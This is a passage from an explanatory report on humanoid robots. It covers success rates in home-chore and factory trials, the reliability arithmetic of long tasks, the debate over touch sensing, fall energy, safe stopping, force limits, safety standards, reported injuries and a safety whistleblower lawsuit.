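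Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per home and $\rho$ measures how much more alike two results from the same home are than two from different homes. Calculating $\rho$ would require the results for each home. If it were 0.1, which is only a guess, the multiplier would be 2.3, and the 420 trials would be equivalent to about 180 independent ones. The interval would then run from about 49% to 64%.

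Neither interval accounts for how these homes differ from other people's. Figure chose 30 rentals in one prosperous region and supplied the objects. A family's living room might also contain a sleeping dog, a glass of water on the sofa arm and a child who takes the toys back out of the basket.

### What the human data contributed

Figure isolated the effect of pretraining by training a second set of networks with the same design, chore data and evaluation, but without pretraining on Index, its large dataset of recorded human behavior. These networks completed 35 of 420 trials, which Figure reports as 9%, though Park points out that it is 8.3%. None of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, so the pretraining wasn't mainly practice for the test.

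That is a large effect, but the second set of networks started from random numbers, whereas developers normally start from a model that is already trained. Figure's previous controller, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model. The result therefore shows that pretraining on human recordings is much better than no pretraining, but not how it compares with starting from an already trained model.

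A second comparison matters more to a company that wants to sell home robots, because collecting data in every customer's house would make them very expensive to install. Figure had trained a Helix 02 policy on data from the place where it would work. 腾讯科技 reports that Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate with half as much chore data, in homes it had no data from. This is some evidence that Figure can skip collecting data in each home, though at a success rate few customers would accept.

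More human data may raise the rate. Figure trained four models on growing portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure predicted the largest model's error in advance from the smaller ones. The company says Index now grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, as much as 2,100 people would produce by recording at once. But nobody can yet calculate how many more beds a robot would finish making for a given drop in prediction error.

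The videos also give some idea of the robot's speed. In one, it tidied a room in about a minute and a half, using a basket that a person handed it. When it failed to grasp the last object, it tried again from another angle. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A practised person needs perhaps a minute, but in a home the robot's failures matter more than its slowness.

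### Google DeepMind's scores for single tasks

A robot can grip a toy, towel or duvet 2 centimetres off target and usually still succeed. Google DeepMind's July 2026 results for Gemini Robotics 2 include several tasks that need a more precise grip. *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde* (Lellouche, 2026) reports the scores for picking things up from the floor and tying a trash bag. gmagazine reports a range of 32% to 92% for tasks that need several fingers, and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* ranks five of them.

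| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking an object up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | between 36% and 44%, from its place in the order |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The five finger tasks average about 49%, but the average drops to about 38% without unscrewing, which is an easy task. eesel AI criticizes single headline figures in general because a company can change the average a lot by choosing which tasks to include.

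To replace a bulb, a robot has to unscrew the old one and screw in the new one. At these rates, it would manage both about a third of the time (0.92 × 0.36 = 33%), not counting the added difficulty of fetching a new bulb or climbing a stepladder. Lellouche concludes that humanoids still can't do many things without a remote operator. Parada also acknowledges that the model has not reached human-level dexterity.

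None of these scores is directly comparable with Figure's 56%. Tying a bag takes a single skill, while Figure's robot had to walk around a room and get every item right. A robot that ties a knot successfully 44% of the time would almost never finish a chore that required 14 knots.

The newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 did better in laboratory tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

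The gains are almost certainly relative, since a gain of 100 percentage points would mean going from 0% to 100%. For the trash bag task, a 30% relative gain would raise the score from 44% to 57%, and a 100% gain would raise it to 88%. That difference would matter to an owner, but the published range isn't broken down by task. The gains do suggest that the July table is already out of date, and that scores in the 30s and 40s reflect the mid-2026 software more than any fixed limit of the hardware.

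### Robot arms in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, has spent longer than the humanoid makers testing its models in places absent from their training data, but it has used robot arms, some on wheeled bases. Its tests of an earlier model, π0.5, from April 2025, show how much variety in the training data matters. With familiar kinds of object, the full model succeeded 83% of the time, but only 57% when Physical Intelligence left out the data from stationary robots in many other homes. With unfamiliar objects, leaving out the same data reduced the share of instructions the robot followed from 94% to 33%.

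As with Figure's result, the large gain came from data about many places rather than more practice at the test task. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 can now carry out multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances in unfamiliar surroundings, though in the air-fryer example from the previous section, a person talked the robot through the steps. A robot that needs coaching for each new appliance could still be useful, because an owner has to explain a new oven to a human cleaner too, but it is less useful when the owner is out.

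All the scores so far come from the companies that built the systems. The closest thing to an outside check is Artificial Analysis's dishwasher test on a simulated humanoid. The language models it tested had no trained policy for the hands, so their poor result can't confirm or contradict Figure's result. An independent laboratory could repeat Figure's test fairly cheaply, with a few rented flats and a fixed list of chores, if the makers lent it the robots.

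### Why 99% per step isn't enough

Long chores are hard mainly because errors multiply. Suppose a chore has 30 steps, such as opening a cupboard, grasping a plate and letting go of it, and that the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that all 30 succeed is

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

so the robot fails at about one chore in four. Figure's dishwasher video from the previous section had 61 actions. At 99% each, a run of that length would succeed only 54% of the time.

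To get 99% for the whole chore of 30 steps, each step has to succeed with probability

$$0.99^{1/30} \approx 0.9997$$

or 99.97%, which allows about one failure in 3,000 steps. Helix 2.5 is a long way from that. To clear 14 toys 99% of the time it would need about 99.93% per toy, and its implied rate is 94%. Failures per toy would have to fall nearly ninetyfold.

Retries make this much less hopeless than it looks. If the robot notices a failed step with probability $d$ and then tries once more, the success rate per step rises from $p$ to

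$$p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $d = 0.8$, the success rate is 99.79% per step and 94% for the chore. Perfect detection would raise these to 99.99% and 99.7%. So improving a robot's ability to notice its own mistakes can help as much as improving its hands. Helix 2.5's second attempt at the last toy is a small example, and 腾讯科技 also describes the robot backing away, changing its stance or walking round to the other side of the bed after an error. The calculation assumes that a second attempt is possible and no harder than the first, which isn't true for a dropped wine glass.

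Proving high reliability also takes a lot of testing. If a robot does a chore 300 times without a failure, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 99%. Figure ran 140 trials per chore, so even a perfect score would have established a success rate of only about 98% or higher at the same confidence level. Strictly speaking, the evaluator would have to repeat the tests after a software update.

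How much reliability an owner needs depends on the chore. A robot given five chores a day would leave about two unfinished every day at Figure's 56% completion rate, and about one every 20 days at 99%. A toy left under the sofa does no harm, but a tap left running could cost thousands of dollars, so even one failure in 1,000 might be too many for chores that involve running water.

### Factory records

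Factory records are longer because the same robot repeats the same job for months. Through much of 2025, Figure's robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, moved sheet-metal parts from a rack to a welding fixture. In November 2025, Figure reported that the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. The work contributed to more than 30,000 X3 cars, a number that Sacra's *figure ai* also gives.

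Figure's targets for each shift were to place more than 99% of parts correctly and to need no interventions. It did not publish how often people actually stepped in, so it is unclear how much supervision the robot needed. A 99% success rate over 90,000 parts would still allow 900 errors, or one about every 83 minutes. The robot would have needed someone nearby for the whole shift if a technician had to clear each error, but it might have needed almost nobody if it cleared most of them itself.

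The deployment exposed weaknesses that short demonstrations can't. Sacra reports that the forearm and wrist electronics caused reliability problems, and that Figure redesigned them for Figure 03 with simpler heat management. A wrist packs motors, sensors and wiring into a small joint that bends thousands of times a day. Figure has since placed 40 Figure 03 robots at the same plant, which suggests that BMW found the first trial worth continuing, at least as an investment in the technology. According to 腾讯科技, Figure has also run Helix 02 on a logistics task for 200 hours without human control, again with training data from the place where the robots worked.

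In newer factory tests, Google DeepMind worked with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz at operating car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them in containers in the order the line needed them, a job known as kitting. The success rate was 96%, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). ifeng reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line.

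But 凤凰网科技 notes that the companies disclosed neither the number of trials nor how long the task took, and that the project is still a proof of concept. The 96% could also refer to either single brackets or whole containers. If it refers to brackets and a container holds ten, only about two-thirds of containers would be right (0.96^10 = 66%). If it refers to containers, one in 25 is wrong, and a worker at the next station could probably catch those errors. Even then, a car plant would want far fewer errors before it removed the person who checks.

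The 96% and 56% results are reasonably consistent with each other. At Mercedes, the robot had weeks of training for one job with a narrow set of parts. In the Bay Area, Figure's robot faced a new room and new objects each time, with no preparation on site. A maker can improve reliability through preparation, but a home robot's $20,000 price doesn't leave much money for weeks of engineering per household.

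### Construction, electrical work, plumbing and painting

Trade work is harder than most chores. Electricians and plumbers work overhead and inside walls, diagnose faults they can't see, and can cause a fire or a flood with one loose connection. There is little evidence that humanoids can do any of this. Subtracting the uses that Counterpoint listed for the first half of 2026 leaves at most about 660 robots that could have gone to building sites, repair work and private homes combined.

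The best-known example dates from 2018, when the Japanese research institute AIST demonstrated a humanoid called HRP-5P lifting a sheet of plasterboard, carrying it to a wall frame and fixing it with screws. The robot did this by itself in a mock-up of a building site. This showed that a humanoid body can do the job, using older methods that relied on much more hand-written software than current ones do. HRP-5P was still a research machine and was not doing paid construction work.

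In 2024, the Japanese railway company JR West introduced a maintenance machine with a humanoid upper body to paint the metal frames that hold overhead cables and to cut back branches. The machine sits on a crane on a rail vehicle, and an operator in the cab controls its arms while looking through its cameras. It keeps people off ladders, but a person makes every decision, so it provides no evidence about whether robots can do this work autonomously.

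The largely autonomous robots that contractors pay for look nothing like people. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings at positions taken from a digital building plan. Dusty Robotics makes a small wheeled printer that marks the layout of walls on a bare floor. Canvas built a machine that sprays and sands drywall, and the lift manufacturer Schindler has one that drills anchor holes in lift shafts. Each does one repetitive part of a trade, and tradespeople set it up and do the rest. Like factory robots, these machines succeed because people have narrowed the job to something a machine can do reliably.

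The measured humanoid task closest to wiring and plumbing is screwing in a light bulb, which resembles tightening a terminal screw or starting a nut on a pipe thread. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at it 36% of the time in good light with the socket in reach, whereas an electrician tightens screws by feel behind a junction box. Humanoids look much closer to being able to tidy the site, carry materials and hold a board in place, since these jobs are more like the tasks with toys and brackets, so a humanoid might plausibly work as a labourer's assistant well before it could work as an electrician.

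### The dispute over touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, gave the best-known reason for doubt in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He argues that companies are training robot hands on the wrong data, because video of people working doesn't record what their hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, and people use them constantly to adjust their grip. Brooks cites an experiment in which researchers numbed a volunteer's fingertips, and she took several times as long to light a match even though she could still see it.

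He also argues that learning from large amounts of data worked for speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record sound and pictures. Nobody has done the same for touch, so he thinks collecting more video won't close the gap.

The July scores from Google DeepMind are roughly what Brooks would expect. Robots scored 92% at unscrewing a bulb, which requires gripping something already in line with its thread and turning it. They scored 36% at screwing one in, which requires finding the thread. People do that by feeling for the moment when the bulb drops into place. The lowest score was for using a dustpan, which has to press against the floor with steady force. The number of steps could also explain the difference between the bulb scores. Screwing in a bulb takes more steps than unscrewing one, and by the arithmetic above, that alone would lower the score.

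The Helix 2.5 result counts against the broadest version of Brooks's claim. Recordings of people raised success on beds, towels and toys from 8% to 56%, so robots can evidently learn a good deal about using their hands and bodies from human data. But these chores don't need a very precise touch. A duvet corner can land anywhere in the top third of the bed, and nothing breaks if the robot squeezes a soft toy too hard. Brooks could still be right about tasks that need more precise touch, such as handling buttons, plugs and eggs.

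Figure doesn't rely on vision alone either. The Decoder describes demonstrations in which Figure's newest robot, with touch sensors in its fingertips, takes a single pill from a medicine box, unscrews a bottle cap and pushes 5 millilitres out of a syringe. These are the sort of tasks Brooks has in mind. Without success rates, the demonstrations show only that the hardware can handle such tasks, and Figure itself calls the results early. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar caution at Google DeepMind, where Rao regards true dexterity as a distant goal and thinks that robots learn far less efficiently than people do.

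The two sides agree that robot hands are poor today but disagree about whether more of the current kind of training will fix them. The quick progress from Gemini Robotics 2 to 2.5 is some evidence for the optimists, particularly if the gift-box bows and the pipetting were among the tasks that improved most. One bracket job at Mercedes took weeks of training, though a person would learn it in minutes, which is some evidence for Brooks.

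A fairly simple experiment could narrow the disagreement. A laboratory could train one controller with fingertip sensors and another without them, using the same number of demonstrations, and test both on screwing in bulbs and pushing plugs into sockets. If they scored about equally, a lack of touch would not be what holds current robots back. If the controller with sensors did much better, makers would have a strong reason to record touch as well as video, and a dataset such as Index, however fast it grows, would need people to wear gloves that measure touch.

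## Falls, collisions and the problem of stopping safely

Some of a humanoid robot's failures, such as leaving a toy on the carpet, hurt no one, but it could injure someone by falling, swinging an arm too fast or dropping a knife. The standard way to stop a fixed industrial arm is to cut the power, which causes brakes to lock the joints and hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting it can make the robot fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

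### How the body can injure someone

Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, ranks falling as the main safety concern with humanoids. He led a study group on them at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and warns that one could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person beneath it. A toddler weighs perhaps 12 kilograms, less than a fifth of the robot's weight. Being trapped is a separate danger from the blow because someone else has to lift the robot off, and an elderly owner may live alone.

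A robot that stays upright can still hit someone with an arm, a leg or its whole body. It can also pinch a finger in its elbow or crush a hand between its hip and a cupboard. An object it carries, such as a pan of hot oil, may be more dangerous than the robot itself. Freezing doesn't always help, because a robot that freezes while pouring boiling water keeps pouring it.

The battery is another hazard. A crushed lithium-ion cell can short-circuit, overheat and set fire to the cells next to it, and a home robot probably charges indoors while people sleep. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks, though sparks alone don't prove that the battery failed. When Figure wanted its retired robots to jump into molten steel, every foundry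 it contacted in the United States and Mexico refused to have lithium-ion batteries in its equipment, but one in Finland eventually agreed, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026).

ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) has a similar list. Its contents pages include entries for batteries, power failure, the robot's shape, collisions, instability while the robot travels or carries a load, mental stress, and the robot's autonomous decisions.

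### How much energy a fall releases

The energy of a fall is

$$E = mgh$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared, and $h$ is how far its centre of mass drops. In a standing robot about 1.7 metres tall, the centre of mass is roughly 0.9 metres above the floor. When the robot lies flat it is about 0.1 metres up, so $h$ is 0.8 metres. If the robot first crouches until its centre of mass is at 0.4 metres, $h$ is only 0.3 metres.

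| Robot | Fall from standing (0.8 m) | Fall from a crouch (0.3 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kg, about the weight of 1X's NEO | 235 joules | 88 joules |
| 70 kg, a typical full-size humanoid | 549 joules | 206 joules |

A 5-kilogram dumbbell would have to fall 4.8 metres to release 235 joules, and more than 11 metres to release 549. A person under a falling robot absorbs only part of this energy, because the floor and the robot's joints take the rest. But the energy is spread unevenly over the robot's body. If a 1.7-metre robot topples like a rigid plank, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour).

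Crouching affects the energy of a fall slightly more than weight does. A 70-kilogram robot that crouches before it tips over releases less energy than a 30-kilogram robot that topples from standing. But a light robot is safer in every fall, whereas crouching helps only if the robot has time to complete it.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Like a person, a humanoid robot stays upright by constantly making small corrections, so locking its joints isn't a safe way to stop it. If the brakes froze it mid-step, it would topple.

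The American company Agility Robotics had this problem with Digit, a humanoid that moves goods in warehouses and factories. Its *Built for the Real World* reports that early versions had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller but put it outside the robot, so Digit fell whenever it lost communication with the controller.

Agility Robotics then moved the safety controller on board and added a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down under control and then cuts the power. A category 0 stop cuts it at once. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit's motors stay on until the robot can stop without falling over. Digit now stops the same way if it loses communication.

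Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, can also lower itself when someone comes near. In a promotional video described in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), it drops to its knees as a person walks round a corner. It can instead step aside or stand still, depending on the kind of human presence it detects. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, but Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 is meant to work without them.

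A controlled stop depends on the balance software and the leg motors, and a fault in one of these may be the reason the robot has to stop. An onboard safety controller can detect that the main software has crashed, but it also needs a simpler way to lower the robot. Makers could give the controller a separate crouching routine, or fit dampers that let the legs fold slowly without power. Another option is a supported stop, in which the robot leans on a worktop or sits on a chair before the power goes off. Laboratories often hang a robot from an overhead frame for the same reason, but this is hardly practical in a hallway.

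Other measures reduce the harm when the stop fails. A soft cover spreads the force of a blow over more skin and a longer time, but Prather and Keller found that nearly all humanoids have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. The exceptions are those made by 1X and Clone. Makers can also use joints that give way when someone pushes them, and limit the force each motor can apply. A wheeled base is a simpler measure, provided it is wide and heavy enough to stand without power.

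### Keeping a safe distance

A robot that always stops before anyone can touch it doesn't need to be soft. Standards for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, include a formula for the distance this takes:

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ is the speed of the person walking toward the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed. $T_r$ is the reaction time, from when the person appears to when the robot starts braking, and $T_s$ is the time the robot then needs to stop. $B$ is the distance the robot covers while braking. $C$ is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensors register it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

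Suppose the robot walks at 1.4 metres per second and the person at 1.6, the value the standards use when nothing measures the person's speed. Assume that the robot brakes evenly to a halt in 0.5 seconds and that $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ add up to 0.3 metres.

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.2 s | Reaction time 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.12 m | 2.40 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.28 m | 1.40 m |
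| Robot's travel while braking | 0.35 m | 0.35 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 2.05 m | 4.45 m |

Each extra second of reaction time adds 3 metres to the separation needed for a safe stop, because the robot and the person approach each other at a combined 3 metres per second. A planner that needs a second to interpret a scene is therefore far too slow to trigger the stop.

Facing worktops in a kitchen are often only 1 to 1.2 metres apart. Slowing the robot has a limited effect because the person keeps walking. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second that reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in another 0.3 needs about 1.2 metres between itself and the person, who covers 0.8 metres of that. It would have to stop whenever anyone reached past it for a glass, and nobody could hand it a plate.

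If the robot needs two seconds to crouch safely, the required distance at the shorter reaction time rises from 2.05 metres to 4.45. Warehouses have that much room. Agility Robotics describes its goal for Digit 5 as "cooperative safety", which means working in the same space as people but at a safe distance. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, expects the company to reach homes through industry. Keeping a safe distance is a sensible goal for a factory aisle, but it does little to bring the company closer to home use.

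### Limits on force and speed

If a robot can't keep its distance from people, any contact has to be harmless. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) set a maximum force for each part of the body, and these limits have since moved into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about the legal side of humanoids. For sustained contact, such as a hand caught between the robot and a table, the limit is 65 newtons on the face, 110 on the abdomen and 140 on the chest or hand. (A 1-kilogram bag of sugar weighs about 10 newtons.) The limits double for a brief bump where the person can move away, but the specification permits no such bumps to the head.

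The same specification treats the body as a spring to work out how fast a robot may be moving when it hits someone:

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

$F_{max}$ is the force limit, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, $m_H$ is the mass of the part that gets pushed, and $m_R$ is the moving mass of the robot. For an adult chest, the specification uses 25 newtons per millimetre and 40 kilograms, and the limit for a brief bump is 280 newtons. The specification was written for robot arms, so it gives only a rough estimate for a walking robot. If $m_R$ is the robot's whole mass, a 70-kilogram humanoid could walk into someone's chest at no more than 0.35 metres per second and a 30-kilogram one at no more than 0.43. Both speeds are less than a third of normal walking pace.

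A soft cover raises the limit. With padding that compresses by a millimetre for every 10 newtons, the 30-kilogram robot could move at 0.80 metres per second. The padding would have to compress by 28 millimetres without bottoming out, so a thin fabric suit wouldn't be enough. Reducing the robot's weight alone raises the limit much less, because even the lighter robot hits with most of the mass of an adult torso.

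Strength is harder to reconcile with these limits. Holding up NEO's claimed load of 25 kilograms takes about 245 newtons, or 123 per arm, which is nearly twice the 65-newton limit for a face pressed against a wall. Motors that limited each arm to 65 newtons would be safer, but the robot couldn't lift much more than 13 kilograms. A robot that does heavy chores must therefore be able to exert more force than is safe on a person, and its software has to distinguish lifting a load from pressing on someone.

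### Whose bodies the limits protect

The force limits come largely from research at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. This was a reasonable basis for factory limits because the people near the machines are working adults, and a limit set at the onset of pain leaves some margin before injury.

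Children were not among the volunteers. A child's ribs and skull are different from an adult's, and a small child has much less mass to resist a push. A toddler's head is about 80 to 90 centimetres above the floor, close to where a standing humanoid's hands hang, so an ordinary swing of the robot's arm could hit the child's head, a kind of contact that the specification rules out for adults.

An 85-year-old with brittle bones might break a wrist at a force that a factory worker would barely notice. She might also lose her balance after a gentle push well below every limit and break a hip when she falls. The limits apply only to the point of contact, not to a fall that follows. Makers of home robots would need new measurements, but researchers can't ethically measure pain thresholds in toddlers. Accident records, crash-test dummies and computer models of the body are probably the best substitutes.

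The IEEE group expects that humanoids will eventually touch and hold people on purpose, for example when helping someone out of bed. Prather and Keller say the current standard for collaborative robots does not cover this kind of contact.

### What makes a function safety-rated

A safety-rated function in the robot has to enforce all of these limits. The machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1 grades such functions by reliability, from *a* to *e*. At performance level *d*, which robot makers commonly aim for, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour of operation. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's onboard safety controller supports functions at this level.

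Engineers usually establish such a number by adding up the known failure rates of sensors, relays and processors, rather than by waiting for failures. They then duplicate the important parts. A speed limiter might have two sensors on the same joint, each with its own processor, and stop the motor if the two readings differ. Both sets would have to fail at about the same time for the arm to speed up unnoticed.

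None of this works well for a learned model. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and its mistakes don't typically come from wear. It may miss a child under a blanket every time because its training images included nothing similar. Running two copies doesn't help, since both make the same mistake. Engineers also can't find the error in advance by reading through billions of parameters.

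Testing could in principle replace this analysis, but it would take a great many operating hours. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a maker would need about 3 million hours without one. Claims Journal reports that Agility Robotics has logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the company could only claim, with the same confidence, a rate below one in about 22,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock could collect 3 million hours in about four months, if the maker left the model unchanged.

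The gap is also large when calculated from detection accuracy. Suppose a model that detects nearby people misses one person in 10,000, and someone crosses the robot's path ten times an hour. The model would miss someone once every 1,000 hours on average. Most of those people would come to no harm, but the rate of misses would still be a thousand times the permitted rate of dangerous failures.

Agility Robotics nevertheless runs human detection on board Digit 5, using an Nvidia safety computer. It is also contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety functions. The company wants makers to measure how often a model fails and under what conditions, then keep monitoring it after delivery in case its performance gets worse. Both requirements are sensible, but the arithmetic above still applies, and it isn't yet clear what failure rate a certifier will accept for a model of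 this kind.

The usual workaround is to leave the learned controller uncertified and put a simple, safety-rated limiter between it and the motors, so that the arm never exceeds a set speed or force, whatever movement the controller commands. This works well for arms but badly for legs, because a robot that stumbles may need a sudden, forceful step to stay upright, and a limiter that blocks the step will cause the fall.

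### Technical standards in late 2026

No published standard fully addresses the risk of a balancing robot falling over, according to Prather. The main documents cover robots working in different settings.

| Document | What it covers | Private homes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | No | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Yes | 2014 edition published; revision awaiting approval in June 2026 |
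| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance | No | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Yes | Published |
| IEEE study group report | Recommendations on classification, stability and human contact | Discussed | Published in September 2025; not a standard |

ISO 10218 is the long-established standard for factory robots. BSI, the British standards body, points out that it does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. Neither standard therefore fully covered a walking robot in a factory, and ISO 25785-1 is an attempt to fill that gap.

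The new draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes household robots, robots that perform in theme parks, and any robot whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. Humanoid Liability estimates that the standard will be published in 2027. A project listed in DIN's *Robotics* began preparing the German and European version in March 2026.

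The revision of ISO 13482 matters more for homes. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026. The draft sets conditions for physical contact between robots and people and adds material on functional safety. The 2014 edition predates every humanoid now on sale. ISO is also preparing a common set of rules for industrial and service robots. In the working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, ISO recognises that service robots may deal with people of any age or ability, but finding force limits that are safe for all of them is harder.

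UL 3300, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers fire, electric shock and injury from moving parts in consumer and commercial robots. A maker could have a home humanoid's battery and charger tested against it today, but it is less clear how much such testing would reveal about a fall on the stairs.

The IEEE group proposed dividing the work on that missing part, with the standards body ASTM leading on test methods, the IEEE on measures of performance and ISO on safety thresholds. The trade site Rocking Robots reports that one possible measure is the position of the robot's centre of mass, tracked in real time. The robot can no longer recover once its centre of mass drifts too far beyond its feet, so the measurement could trigger a crouch before then.

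Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lag behind the technology. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety barriers within 18 months, before the rules for doing so are ready. Whether a maker has to follow any of these standards depends on the law where it sells the robot.

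### Injuries so far

The best-documented injuries come from shows. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, north-west China. A kindergarten boy leaned in close, and the robot hit him in the stomach with a spinning kick. He crouched in pain but was reportedly not seriously hurt. Lim also lists two earlier cases. In March, a G1 injured a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi Province, and at a robot sports event, a robot left its track and ran into a spectator.

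*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot in Xinjiang was working "as intended". They may well be right, because robots in shows like this usually repeat a programmed routine, and a programmed kick can hit a child who steps into its path even if the software has no fault. A rope two metres from the robot would have prevented the injury more cheaply than any sensor.

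Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. That is below the adult limit of 110 newtons for steady pressure on the abdomen and less than half the limit for a brief blow, so if the figure is right, a kick within the adult limits doubled a child over. But the figure is probably too low, because 100 newtons is only the weight of a 10-kilogram object at rest. A leg with an effective mass of 2 kilograms that hit at 3 metres per second and stopped within 2 centimetres would exert an average force of 450 newtons.

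Agility Robotics argues that makers whose demonstration robots strike people have not prioritised safety. Agility competes with those makers, but the criticism is fair where a robot performs fast kicks within a child's reach. These cases are weak evidence of how often humanoids injure people, because news outlets report incidents that someone filmed, while minor injuries in laboratories and warehouses may never become public. None of the three incidents involved a robot doing housework.

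### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

A lawsuit against Figure may eventually make some internal test results public. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). His warning that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025) drew the most attention.

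The complaint bases this on impact tests of the Figure 02, according to Mike Kalil's blog post *'Skull-Cracking Force'*. Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure "gutted" a safety plan after showing it to investors. He also claims, according to Gizmodo, that Figure had no formal safety procedures or incident-reporting system when he arrived.

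A Figure spokesperson replied that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. As of early December 2026, no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

The claim about force is physically plausible. If an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms hit an adult's head at 5 metres per second, the peak force would be about 2,800 newtons, using ISO/TS 15066's values for the skull's stiffness and mass. Laboratory tests suggest that this much force can fracture thinner parts of the skull, such as the temple. Many other full-size humanoids could presumably hit as hard, so it matters more what prevents the arm from reaching that speed near a person, and how often that protection fails. Figure retired the Figure 02 in September 2026, so tests done on it would need repeating on the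 Figure 03, which has softer coverings but is still full-size.

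## Recognising danger and refusing unsafe instructions

A humanoid can stay within every limit on speed and force and still injure someone. It can fill a bath with water at 60°C, which scalds an adult badly within about five seconds. It can hand a woman her husband's heart tablets, or leave a pan of oil on a lit burner while it carries dinner to the table. A force sensor would detect nothing unusual in these cases, because the danger comes from what the objects are and who will use them.

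Preventing this sort of harm is called semantic safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of common-sense constraints too numerous to list in full, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

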